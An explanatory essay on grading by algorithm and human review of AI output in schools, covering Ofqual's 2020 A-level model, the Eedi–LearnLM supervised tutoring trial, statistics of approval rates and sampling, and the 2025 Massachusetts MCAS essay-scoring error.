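In Ofqual's illustrative table, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. Amina is one of 20 students, so her arrival raises the school's predicted share of A* grades by a twentieth of the difference, about 1.8 percentage points. The past share was zero, so the model predicts A* grades for 1.8% of 20 students, or 0.36 of a student, which rounds down to zero. Her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*, but she gets an A unless the national adjustment in the last step raises her grade.

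The same arithmetic raises the predicted share with at least an A from 5% to 8.6%, or 1.7 students, which rounds up to two. The student ranked second, just behind Amina, therefore gets an A instead of a B. Amina's excellent GCSEs raised that student's grade but not her own. The model was working as designed, because Ofqual used earlier results only to describe whole classes.

She would have kept her A* in a small enough class. Ofqual accepted that no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a handful of students, so the teachers' grades stood if a class averaged fewer than five students over that year and earlier ones. For averages between five and 15, the model combined the teachers' grades with its statistical predictions, giving the teachers' grades less weight as the class grew. At an average of eight students, the teachers' grades counted for 70%.

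### Who lost and who gained

Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% came out lower than the teachers had proposed, 58.7% stayed the same and 2.2% went up. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% were within one grade of the teachers' proposals. That is correct, but a student can lose a university place over one grade, and about 25,000 grades fell by two or more. Because these figures count grades and most students take three subjects, the share of students with at least one lowered grade was probably higher than 39%.

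The small-class rule affected Latin grades much more than psychology grades. In Latin, 72% of schools had so few students that the teachers' grades stood, and the share of A* grades ended up 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, 8% of schools had such small classes, and the share of A* grades was 0.2 points above the prediction.

Ofqual had expected this. Using 2019 data, it had simulated what would happen if teachers put 30% of students one grade too high, and had predicted an excess of 7.8 points in Latin. It could have cancelled the excess nationally by marking down the larger classes, but it decided that students in those classes should not get lower grades because of generous grading elsewhere. This choice was defensible if a grade only describes one student. It is harder to defend if students also use their grades to compete for places, because a student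 in a class of 30 is then at a disadvantage when someone in a class of four is graded generously.

Private schools raised their share of grades at A or above from 43.9% to 48.6%. This was an increase of roughly a tenth, and comprehensive schools had a similar proportional rise. The share at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large classes, rose only from 20.5% to 20.8%. Class size is a likely reason for the difference, though Ofqual attributed the uneven gains to normal year-to-year variation.

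Results came out on 13 August. The withdrawal notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records the decision four days later to award the teachers' grades after all. Students kept the calculated grade if it was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This helped students like Amina, but it also caused the grade inflation that Ofqual had built the model to prevent. Teachers had put 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% of actual results in 2019. The change did not help students whose teachers had graded cautiously.

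### The reviews that took place

In April 2020, Ofqual consulted the public on what the adjustment should aim for. In April and May, it worked with technical experts from across the exam sector to compare eleven versions of the model. It also had an External Advisory Group, which could only advise.

The main test was to predict the 2019 results as if those exams had never happened, then compare the predictions with the real grades. The chosen model predicted the exact grade for 68% of history students, 61% of mathematics students and 27% of Italian students. Ofqual's more favourable headline figure was that in 51 of 55 subjects, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of students. That count excludes schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. With all schools included, it drops to 41 of 55. Excluding the smallest classes was fair, since the model would not be grading them,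 but it still partly set the grades in classes of five to nine students.

The test was also a best case because it assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly. Even then, about 33,000 of the 84,000 mathematics students in the 2019 data would have received a different grade from the one they earned. Ofqual replied that ordinary marking is about as unreliable, because examiners often award a grade that differs from the one the senior examiner would have given. The comparison is useful, but students who doubt an exam mark can ask someone to look at their script again. Students in 2020 had no script, and much of the evidence used to grade them was about other people.

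In all eight subjects that Ofqual used for its main comparison, one version of the model was slightly more accurate than the version Ofqual chose. This more accurate version relied less on a school's past results when past classes had been small. Ofqual rejected it because its errors were more closely related to the make-up of schools, such as the share of girls or of students with special educational needs. The equality check therefore affected which version Ofqual used.

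Statisticians from outside the exam sector could have pressed Ofqual on the weaknesses of these tests. The Royal Statistical Society, the UK's professional body for statisticians, offered two of its fellows as advisers that spring. They never joined, because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the Society believed would stop them from commenting on the model even after results came out. Ofqual had a good reason for secrecy until schools sent in their rankings in June, since a school that knew the formula might have changed what it submitted. An agreement that expired on results day, 13 August, would have protected the process and left the advisers free to explain or criticise it afterwards.

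No outside body had the job of checking the model either. On 12 August the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics in the UK, said it was not its role to regulate how public bodies use models in their operations. Two days later the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked it to review the models and how the regulators had developed them. The Office agreed, but Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reports that the review would not consider the effect on individual results or the best way to award grades without exams. Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the Society, told the magazine that the lack of transparency had caused "significant distress for thousands of students".

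The Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, covers England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. All four had combined teachers' grades, rankings and earlier results, and Ofqual and the other regulators had to abandon their algorithms, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models*. Because four separate regulators missed, or accepted, similar problems, it is hard to blame one careless team. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models to award*, the Office for Statistics Regulation also worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash, even models that could do some good.

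### Why checks on groups missed unfairness to individuals

Ofqual ran one of its two checks for unfairness before choosing the model. It examined whether the predictions for 2019 were too high or too low at schools with more girls, more poor students, or more students from particular ethnic groups. The effects were small. The largest was in GCSE history, where the predicted share of students reaching grade 4 was 1.6 percentage points too high when the share of white students on free school meals was ten percentage points higher.

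After the calculation, Ofqual compared the gaps between groups of students in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. It used 471,229 A-level entries from 2020 and took account of earlier results. It found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, and there is no particular reason to doubt that finding. But Ofqual had aimed to keep existing gaps the same, so it used the gaps from earlier years as its standard. A model that gives each school roughly its past results is likely to pass such a check.

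Neither analysis singled out students who are much better than their school's recent record, such as Amina, who may be rich or poor and of any ethnic background. Suppose she loses a grade, and with it her university place, while a weak class at a similar school gets better grades than it would have earned in the exam. The average error across the two schools is then close to zero, and so is the average for poor students if both schools are poor.

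Ofqual's own tests contained a hint of this. Its predictions for A-level biology were less accurate at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual argued that this did not put those schools at a disadvantage, because the errors went in both directions. That may be true for a school, where errors can average out over many grades, but a student whose biology grade is too low is not helped by a classmate's being too high.

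The other hint came from GCSE English language, where schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the predicted results did. Ofqual took this as a sign that the model would not widen any gap in attainment. It also meant that the model kept schools' results closer to their past results than exams would have, so students in an unusually good year would get lower grades.

Even the group results vary by grade, which a single average per group would hide. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at A and A*, but larger for poorer students at the lower grades.

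A simple count would have exposed the problem. Ofqual could have taken every student who came top of a class in 2019 with an A*, counted how many would have lost it under the model, and then looked at the schools with no A* in the previous three years. It already had the data and the model, but it seems to have lacked someone who would think first of the student at the top of the class.

### What educators see that a technical test leaves out

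In *Lost in Translation*, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied how educational aims change when computer scientists turn them into prediction problems. They interviewed 15 education researchers and practitioners for about an hour each, and each interview focused on a published paper that applied machine learning to education. The nine papers discussed came from major AI conferences and covered topics such as dropout, essay scoring and graduate admissions.

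A typical dropout paper uses past records, such as grades and attendance, to train a model to predict which students left. Most of the technical discussion is about how closely the predictions match what happened. All 15 experts raised problems outside that part of the work. Ten criticised relying on a single number, such as the on-time graduation rate, as a proxy for student success. A college could improve that number by discouraging students who need an extra year, and the model's predictions would be just as accurate.

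Liu and colleagues say problems arise in translating an educational aim into something a computer can predict, and in turning that prediction into action. Even a very accurate risk score is worth little if nobody knows who will see it and what they will do for the student.

The interviews are limited because Liu and colleagues recruited the experts through their own professional networks and let them state which papers they preferred to discuss. The experts were also judging research papers, which can leave out issues that a school would resolve before using the system. The study is good evidence that education experts notice different problems from those discussed in machine learning papers, but it does not show how often their advice would have led to a better system.

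Both steps went wrong in the 2020 model. Ofqual's first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. To compare models, it measured the share of students whose predicted grade matched the real one, and it defined fairness as the absence of new gaps between groups. These are reasonable measures, but neither gives special weight to students whose results the model could not produce at all. At the second step, Ofqual used the prediction directly as the grade. A forecast that is right for 61% of mathematics students might be a sensible basis for offering extra lessons, but it is a poor basis for a final result that universities will treat as fact.

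Teachers and community members can also catch faults that a developer may not recognise as faults. Public schools in Hawaiʻi have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and they are quickly adopting generative AI. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu. The educators discussed cases in which AI had misrepresented Hawaiian culture, then designed tools for auditing AI.

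In one example from the study, ChatGPT answered a question about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi by saying that islanders welcomed him at first, that tensions grew, and that the visit ended tragically with his death in 1779. The answer left out that Cook tried to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi, and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A test for false statements would probably pass this answer. The fault is in what the answer omits and whose story it tells, so a reviewer has to know the history to notice it.

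The educators' designs prioritized identifying the sources behind an output, seeing whether it represented Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience, and flagging problematic answers. Ordinary auditing software can do versions of all this, but the educators wanted more than a list of links. They wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. Some of the tools would also help students learn to question an answer as they checked it.

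Language raises similar problems. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which models mistranslated moʻolelo, the stories that pass on Hawaiian tradition, and dropped the ʻokina, a mark needed to spell Hawaiian words correctly. Few general-purpose tests would cover either error. Some Indigenous communities also object to companies training AI on their recordings and stories without giving anything back, and making the models more accurate would not address that objection.

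Zhao and colleagues caution that the particular harms and designs in their study came from a select group of educators and may not apply elsewhere. A trial would be needed to show whether teachers who use the workshops' designs find more errors. Teachers often lack the hours, tools and training to check AI output, so the researchers propose making auditing a community's work instead of leaving it to each teacher alone. That seems right, provided that the community's members are paid or released from other duties.

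The table applies these different points of view to the 2020 model.

| Reviewer | A question to ask | The answer in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject teacher | Can the best student I have ever taught get the top grade? | In a large class at a school with no recent A*, often not |
| Outside statistician | How accurate is the model if the rankings are wrong? | The 2019 test assumed that they were right |
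| Education researcher | What has "fair" become in the calculation? | Gaps between groups that stay close to those of earlier years |
| Student | What could I have done to get a better grade? | Move up the ranking, though the best grade on offer might still be too low |
| University admissions officer | Does an A mean the same from every applicant? | No, because small classes kept their teachers' more generous grades |
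| Exam board manager | Can four exam boards run this on time and get the same result? | Yes, which was one reason for choosing it |

Ofqual had to give the exam board manager's question a lot of weight because the exam boards needed a method that could handle up to 157 qualifications in parallel. The reviewers in the other rows would also have disagreed with one another. The admissions officer wants grades that mean the same thing everywhere, while the teacher wants room for an exceptional student, and no formula based on past results could fully satisfy both. A mixed group can bring such a conflict into the open before the results do, but someone with authority still has to resolve it.

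### Boards that can say no

The usual proposal is to bring these people together in a standing review board, like the ethics board in Mahajan's framework. Universities already have research ethics boards, which can refuse a study that involves people. But in the United States, software that a university buys to run its own courses does not usually count as research, so these boards may never review an exam monitoring system.

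Stanford University has tried something closer to an AI review board, though for research proposals. Applicants to a large AI grant programme had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before receiving funding. A panel from several disciplines considered the harm each project might do to society. *ESR* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, which covered 41 proposals. In a survey of participating researchers, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all of those surveyed were willing to go through it again. This suggests that a board can change designs without alienating the people it reviews. However, the survey measured researchers' opinions and did not test whether their projects became safer.

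Evidence that boards improve results for students is much scarcer. To produce it, a university would have to record which systems its board refused or changed, and compare the results with those from similar systems that were approved unchanged. A university could also help by simply listing each year who sits on the board, what it can stop, how many systems it has refused, and how long each review took. If a board has reviewed 50 systems and refused none, outsiders need to see what it changed to tell whether it is advising people well at an early stage or is a formality.

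Administrators object that review boards are slow, and speed would have mattered in 2020. Exam boards sent Ofqual the calculated grades about a week before results day. A review board that found the problem then could only have let the grades go out or left students without any while universities waited. Its review would have been useful in April and May, when Ofqual was comparing models on 2019 data and could still change the model. A board that meets once a term would have missed that period. A review board needs a few members who can meet within days and a set of test cases they can run without waiting for the full system.

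The opposite complaint is that boards have no authority. The External Advisory Group is an example, and so, in a way, are the two statisticians who never joined. If the people who chose the system can ignore an advisory board, it adds some delay and gives little protection. A board's power should match the stakes, as with checks before adoption. It could stop only systems that grade, select, discipline or investigate students, and it would have a deadline of, say, 15 working days. The head of the institution should have to publish her reasons if she wants to overrule it.

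The rules also have to specify what happens if the board misses its deadline. Treating silence as approval can let the riskiest systems through without review in the busiest weeks of the year, while treating it as refusal lets the board block a project simply by not reviewing it. For a system that sets final grades, blocking a good system usually does less harm than approving a bad one, as long as the institution has another way to grade its students. Ofqual could fall back on teachers' own grades, which were flawed but were what students eventually received.

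## Does it work to have a person approve every output?

The most cautious way to run an AI system in daily use is to hold every output until a person approves it. Vendors often promise this but rarely measure how well it works. Google and Eedi, a British company that provides a maths platform to hundreds of UK secondary schools, measured some of this in a trial in the summer of 2025. They describe the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025).

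### A maths tutor with a teacher behind it

Eedi gives students multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer points to a particular misconception. A student who gets the first question of a unit wrong receives help, then tries the same question again. The trial ran for seven weeks in five schools, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. For this help, it randomly assigned 91 of them to pre-written hints and the other 74 to a live text chat with a tutor. The platform also randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, supervised by a human tutor.

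The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. A supervising tutor saw each message LearnLM drafted and could approve it, edit it or write a new one. She was told to revise a draft until she would be happy to send it as her own. The chat looked the same to students whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages. When they agreed to take part, students knew that tutors might use AI but not in which sessions, so they had no particular reason to be wary of a message from LearnLM.

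LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if we include drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters, or a few words.

Most edits changed the pace, clarity or tone of LearnLM's messages and had little to do with mathematical mistakes. Changes of pace made up 44.3% of edits and typically let a student who had found the answer move on. LearnLM had been told to teach by asking questions, and it often kept asking after the student had had enough. Another 33.6% of edits made the facts or context clearer. In one case LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in the context of a graph, and the tutor changed the question to how many students were in the class. A further 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which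 LearnLM could not do because it had no information about earlier sessions.

The table gives the learning results, adjusted for how well students did before the trial. Each range is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the statistical model is right.

| After getting help, the student... | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
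| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Got at least one question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints on the first two measures. On the last measure, which drew attention, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM session than after a session with a human tutor alone. The interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Google and Eedi put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which leaves about one chance in sixteen that it was no better or was worse. The measure is also narrow, since it is a single question on the same day.

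Bibi Groot, Eedi's behavioural scientist, suggests in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that the difference may exist because LearnLM made students work through their own reasoning, while experienced teachers tended to spot the misconception and fix it as fast as they could. If she is right, the tutors' most common edit, cutting the questions short, may have removed some of what made LearnLM effective. But it may also have stopped bored students from giving up. The trial can't show whether the edits helped, because tutors chose which messages to edit. Randomly sending either the original draft or the tutor's edit would have shown this.

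### Five errors, at least

After the trial, the supervising tutors looked for mistakes and harmful content. They found nothing harmful and five factual errors, which Google and Eedi report as 0.1% of all 3,617 messages. As they describe it, however, the review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited, so it would not have found errors in messages that tutors sent unchanged. LearnLM could therefore have made more than five errors. If 1% of the unchanged messages contained a mistake, that would add 27 errors, all of which would have reached students.

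The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. In one of the five errors, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Because the tutor changed only one character, the message counts towards the 76.4% that tutors approved with little or no change. In another, LearnLM put a Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence. The other three errors were misstatements about the conversation, such as which answer the student had picked.

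No group of students used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial cannot show how much the teacher's checking contributed. It shows only that a teacher with LearnLM did at least about as well as a teacher alone. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* nonetheless takes the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The approval rate partly supports this, but tutors changed a quarter of the messages before students saw them.

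Comparing the Eedi trial with studies of other AI tutors reveals little about supervision, because those studies used different software and learners. In *StudentBench* (2026), with 2,383 participants, AI tutoring raised scores on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, as much as expert human tutoring did. One of the AI tutors cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, which is too little to pay a person to approve messages. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI maths teaching was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

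A larger trial began in the spring of 2026. The public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), lists a target of 1,200 students in ten schools, and Eedi's *Launched* reports 1,525 students. Each student stays in one of four groups for the whole trial. One group gets standard videos and exercises, one gets a human tutor, and two get an AI tutor. In one of the AI groups, the tutor also has information about the student's past work. The main outcome is the score on another company's standardised maths test, which is a clearly better measure than performance on the next quiz question.

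Tutors in this trial still review every AI message before it reaches a student. Eedi expected results by September 2026, but none appear to be public as of early December. The results should show whether the AI tutor works better with access to the student's history, since Eedi chose the group sizes for that comparison. The trial will not test how the AI performs without supervision, because tutors supervise both AI groups.

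### Reading an approval rate

Approval rates are easy to collect, but a high rate doesn't show that the reviewer is catching errors. Suppose a teacher reviews 1,000 marks from an AI grader, approves 980 and corrects the other 20. The log would look the same whether those 20 were the only wrong marks or 200 were wrong and she noticed one in ten, which would leave 180 students with a wrong mark.

The general relationship is

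override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes, and f is the share of correct outputs that she changes anyway. The institution sees only the override rate, and many combinations of the other three produce the same number. In the Eedi trial f was clearly well above zero, since tutors edited hundreds of messages for pace and tone. A low approval rate is just as hard to read, because it could come from a bad system or from a reviewer who rewrites everything to suit her taste.

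Planting errors is the most direct way to measure d. The institution mixes outputs it knows to be wrong into the reviewer's queue and counts how many she corrects. The software must withdraw any she approves before they reach a student, which is easy with a batch of marks and harder in a live chat. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which ones. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If she catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to 67% to 89%. Planted errors should also resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who notices a mark of 95 for a blank page may still miss an essay that deserved 58 and got 64.

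Independent re-grading measures how many errors remain after a person has approved the AI's outputs. A second teacher marks some of the same work without seeing the AI's mark or the first teacher's decision. The sample has to include approved outputs, which the error review in the Eedi trial seems not to have done. If teachers from outside the trial had checked 300 of the unchanged messages and found no errors, the error rate among unchanged messages would very likely be below 1%. Marking is partly a matter of judgement, so two teachers will sometimes disagree when neither has made a mistake, and it helps to know how often they disagree on work that no AI has marked.

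Time per decision is the easiest of these measures to collect, but also the weakest. Reading a 600-word essay takes at least two minutes, so a teacher who approves its mark in six seconds has not read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that she has read it, since she may have been doing something else.

After the trial, Google and Eedi ran a small simulation in which tutors took on more and more sessions until they could no longer cope. From this they estimated that a supervising tutor could handle about 41 sessions an hour. A typical session has about eight messages, so the tutor has roughly 11 seconds per message to read the student's reply, judge the draft and fix it. A maths teacher can probably judge a one-line hint that quickly, but could not judge an essay.

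### When the output is a grade

A wrong grade is harder to spot than a wrong hint because most grades look plausible. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic mainly for programming, on handwritten university exams. Its total marks correlated at 0.97 with those of human markers but were 0.68 marks higher on average, even though the researchers had supplied three files of marking criteria. The correlation does not reflect this difference, because adding the same amount to every student's mark leaves it unchanged.

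The paper's main safeguard is that a person reviews every grade before it becomes official. The reviewer would probably notice a mark that was five too high. An excess of 0.68 is much harder to see, because a reasonable teacher might have given any one of the slightly generous marks. Comparing the class average with a set of scripts that people marked independently would reveal the problem quickly. But a fixed correction would not work for every grader. In a study of 4,315 essays that the paper cites, humans were generally the more lenient markers.

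In *When LLMs Help* (2026), a language model and teaching assistants disagreed substantially about grades in a university course on mathematical proofs. The assistants still found the model's comments useful on student work with major errors. If assistants in such a course approved nearly all of the model's grades, there would be reason to worry that they weren't checking them carefully.

These comparisons measure how far AI marks differ from human ones, but not what a teacher does when she sees the AI's mark first. She may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments that test this on teachers are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on a related task, in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion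 if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Both findings matter for schools, though annotating is simpler than marking an essay. Grading software often lets a marker approve a mark with one click, while changing it may mean opening the script, typing a new number and giving a reason. Attitudes can also change with use. The Eedi tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 during the trial, and one said she had started to feel disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. Both may simply reflect good suggestions. Counting how many planted errors the tutors missed each week would show whether they were also becoming less careful.

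An experiment on teachers would be fairly easy to design. Two random groups would mark the same essays, and one group would also see AI marks, some of which the researchers had deliberately raised or lowered. If teachers working alone give an essay 60 on average, and those who see an altered AI mark of 70 give it 66, the second group has moved six-tenths of the way towards a wrong mark. Repeating the experiment with correct AI marks would show whether seeing them makes teachers more consistent. A school needs both results, because it is desirable for teachers to move somewhat towards the marks of a good grader.

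### How teachers describe their checking

Most of what is known so far about teachers comes from asking them. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried an AI grading platform. Students submitted 936 pieces of work, and in the median class the AI graded 92.2% of submissions. This figure measures how much work went through the software, not how often teachers accepted the results. Students could start the AI grading themselves, and teachers still reviewed the feedback and returned their own grades.

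The teachers liked the written comments better than the scores. One reported that the tool marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although she had set the assessment at 10 points. Another said it took off points for things not in the marking criteria. Among the 13 teachers who answered the survey, 18% rated the feedback as incorrect or misleading. One English teacher's students also asked her whether their grades were accurate, because the comments were so positive and the scores so low. They could do this because they saw both the comments and the scores and had a teacher to ask.

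For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, about which tasks they would hand over to AI. Six would accept substantial AI help with marking quizzes, and those who explained their conditions wanted the AI to have the marking criteria first. The teachers generally delegated work when they could check the output against an outside standard, such as a textbook or an answer key. One teacher generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests and checking them against the book.

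A standard was of little use to teachers who did not know the subject or had no time. One science teacher relied on AI to prepare an unfamiliar topic, and the lesson failed twice before the teacher went back to the textbook. Another teacher had classes of 50 to 70 students and lost a month of lessons to duties such as elections and polio campaigns. The teacher expected colleagues returning to that backlog to stop thinking about whether AI was doing harm. Farooq and colleagues did not observe teachers at work, so the interviews show what teachers believe good checking requires, but not how often they manage it.

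### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that governments put far too much faith in this kind of checking. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. People tend to defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and they also override it when it is right.

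Green's second, more troubling point is that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool that it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. When the tool does harm, the person who was supposed to be watching gets the blame, while the vendor and the officials who chose the tool escape it. A university with a poor essay grader could answer every complaint by pointing out that a lecturer had approved the mark.

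Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the agency's case before the system went into use.

The usual reply is that oversight fails because institutions do it badly. Sterz and colleagues' conditions, for instance, imply that a reviewer can reduce risk if they have enough understanding, power and self-control, and the right intentions. The Eedi trial offers some support for this. Its tutors were experienced teachers who read one or two lines at a time, could rewrite anything, and knew they were responsible for what they sent. They caught at least five errors and made several hundred changes they thought would help the student.

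Those conditions are unusually favourable, largely because the subject was maths. Google and Eedi acknowledge that their questions have precise answers and that the trial provides little evidence about subjects such as history or literature. An adviser who reviews a dropout prediction has an even harder task, because nobody can look up whether the student will leave. Better training would help her use what she knows about the student, but she still couldn't check whether the prediction was right. Green's objection is therefore strongest for predictions about people and weakest for outputs that a competent person can check on the spot.

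Institutions can also make correcting a mark as easy as approving it, or have teachers mark some of the work before they see the AI's mark. Farooq and colleagues cite research in which interfaces that made people think before accepting a suggestion reduced overreliance, though users liked them less. Another option is to give the reviewer more to decide. Stanford SCALE describes Tutor CoPilot, which offers a tutor three possible messages to choose from, edit or regenerate. In a trial with 1,000 elementary school students, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The trial compared these tutors with tutors who had no AI, so it does not show whether choosing among three drafts makes a tutor more alert than approving one.

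Green's demand for evidence still stands. A school that relies on teachers to catch an AI grader's mistakes should know what share they catch, which it can estimate by planting a few dozen errors. If they catch 40%, the school can improve the conditions they review in and test again, or stop using the grader. Even a perfect catch rate would not fix faults in a system's basic rules, like those in Ofqual's model.

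Checking every output is also expensive. In Google and Eedi's simulation, a supervised session cost about £0.86, compared with £1.00 for a human tutor alone. The AI accounted for less than half a penny, and the rest paid for the tutor's time. Using an AI tutor with a person approving every message therefore saves about 14%, but most of the savings that attract schools to AI tutors come from no longer paying that person.

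Eedi plans to let its AI tutor run independently and call in a human moderator when a conversation goes off track, according to Groot, which would put the person on the loop. A trial in 28 schools during the 2026–27 school year already has a looser arrangement. In its registration, *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), the AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a student asks for help. The registration mentions no approval of individual messages. Confused students may well ask for a person, but a student who has just accepted a wrong explanation probably won't.

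## What can people check when there is too much output to read?

A tutor who approves every message, as in the Eedi trial, can supervise only as many conversations as she has time to read. When a system produces more than its reviewers can read, the institution has to choose what they check. They can read a random sample, review cases that a rule or the software marks as doubtful, or respond to alerts, and each method misses different errors.

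### How large a random sample has to be

Suppose a share p of a system's outputs is wrong, and a reviewer draws n of them at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of an AI grader's marks are wrong, a teacher who samples 20 marks has only a 33% chance of including a wrong one. With 40 marks the chance is 55%, and she needs 149 to reach 95%. Once there are thousands of marks, the total barely affects these numbers, so a university with 50,000 marks can use the same sample of 149 as one with 5,000. A teacher with a class of 30 may as well read all the work.

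The formula applies only if the outputs in the sample are independent, meaning that whether one mark is correct doesn't affect the chance that the next one is. Drawing marks one at a time at random from the whole pile meets this condition, but reading a whole class does not. Suppose a department has 50 classes of 30 students, and the grader got all 30 marks wrong in one class because someone uploaded the wrong marking criteria. Again 2% of the marks are wrong. A random sample of 30 marks from across the department has about a 45% chance of including a wrong one, compared with 2% for the 30 marks from a single class picked at random.

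The reviewer must also recognise an error when she sees it. If she recognises a share d of the wrong outputs she reads, p in the formula becomes p × d. A teacher who spots half of the wrong marks needs a sample about twice as large.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one, if she recognises every error | If she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
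| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,995 |

Sampling is a good way to discover that a system has a fault, but it usually misses most of the resulting errors. If 2% of 10,000 marks are wrong, a sample of 149 will turn up about three of the 200 errors. After correcting those three students' marks, someone still has to work out what went wrong and find the other 197.

### Why a 10% check missed 1,400 essays

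Massachusetts uses AI to score the essays in its state school tests, the MCAS. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a temporary technical issue that year led to wrong scores on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The software works from examples that people have scored. A person also scores 10% of the essays afterwards so the state education department can look for discrepancies.

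Ten per cent of the 750,000 essays is 75,000. If the department had drawn these at random, they would have included about 140 of the faulty essays, and the chance of including none would have been effectively zero. The sample was therefore large enough to reveal the fault, and the department did not explain why it didn't.

The human check may have missed the faulty scores because it never included them, for instance if the problem arose after the check or in batches it did not sample. Or the human scorers may have disagreed with the software on those essays without anyone seeing a pattern. A further 140 disagreements among 75,000 essays would lower the overall agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone watching that average to notice, especially if people and software often differ by a point anyway.

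Each year the department sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell found the fault after noticing that some students' scores did not match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the assistant superintendent, re-rated three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

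Under the scoring rules in Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, an elementary-grade essay can earn up to four points for developing an idea and three for standard English. The zero meant that the software had given a nearly perfect essay no credit for either. Anyone who saw the essay next to the score would have known that something was wrong.

Lowell contacted the department, whose testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and rescored the affected essays. The department also rechecked the scores in randomly selected batches and said the issue was resolved in early August. Families usually get the full reports in the autumn, so the correction probably came in time for most of them.

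The department said the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Unless a few students wrote many essays, one of these figures is wrong or measures something else.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that human scoring of 10% of the essays may not yet be enough for high-stakes results. If that share were doubled, people would read twice as many of the wrongly scored essays, but 80% of them would still go unread, and the extra reading would not help if nobody followed up on large disagreements. A rule for handling disagreements would be cheaper. The department could have a person read every long essay that scores zero, and recheck the whole batch whenever a human score differs from the software's by three points or more.

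### Eight tutors and 2,493 conversations
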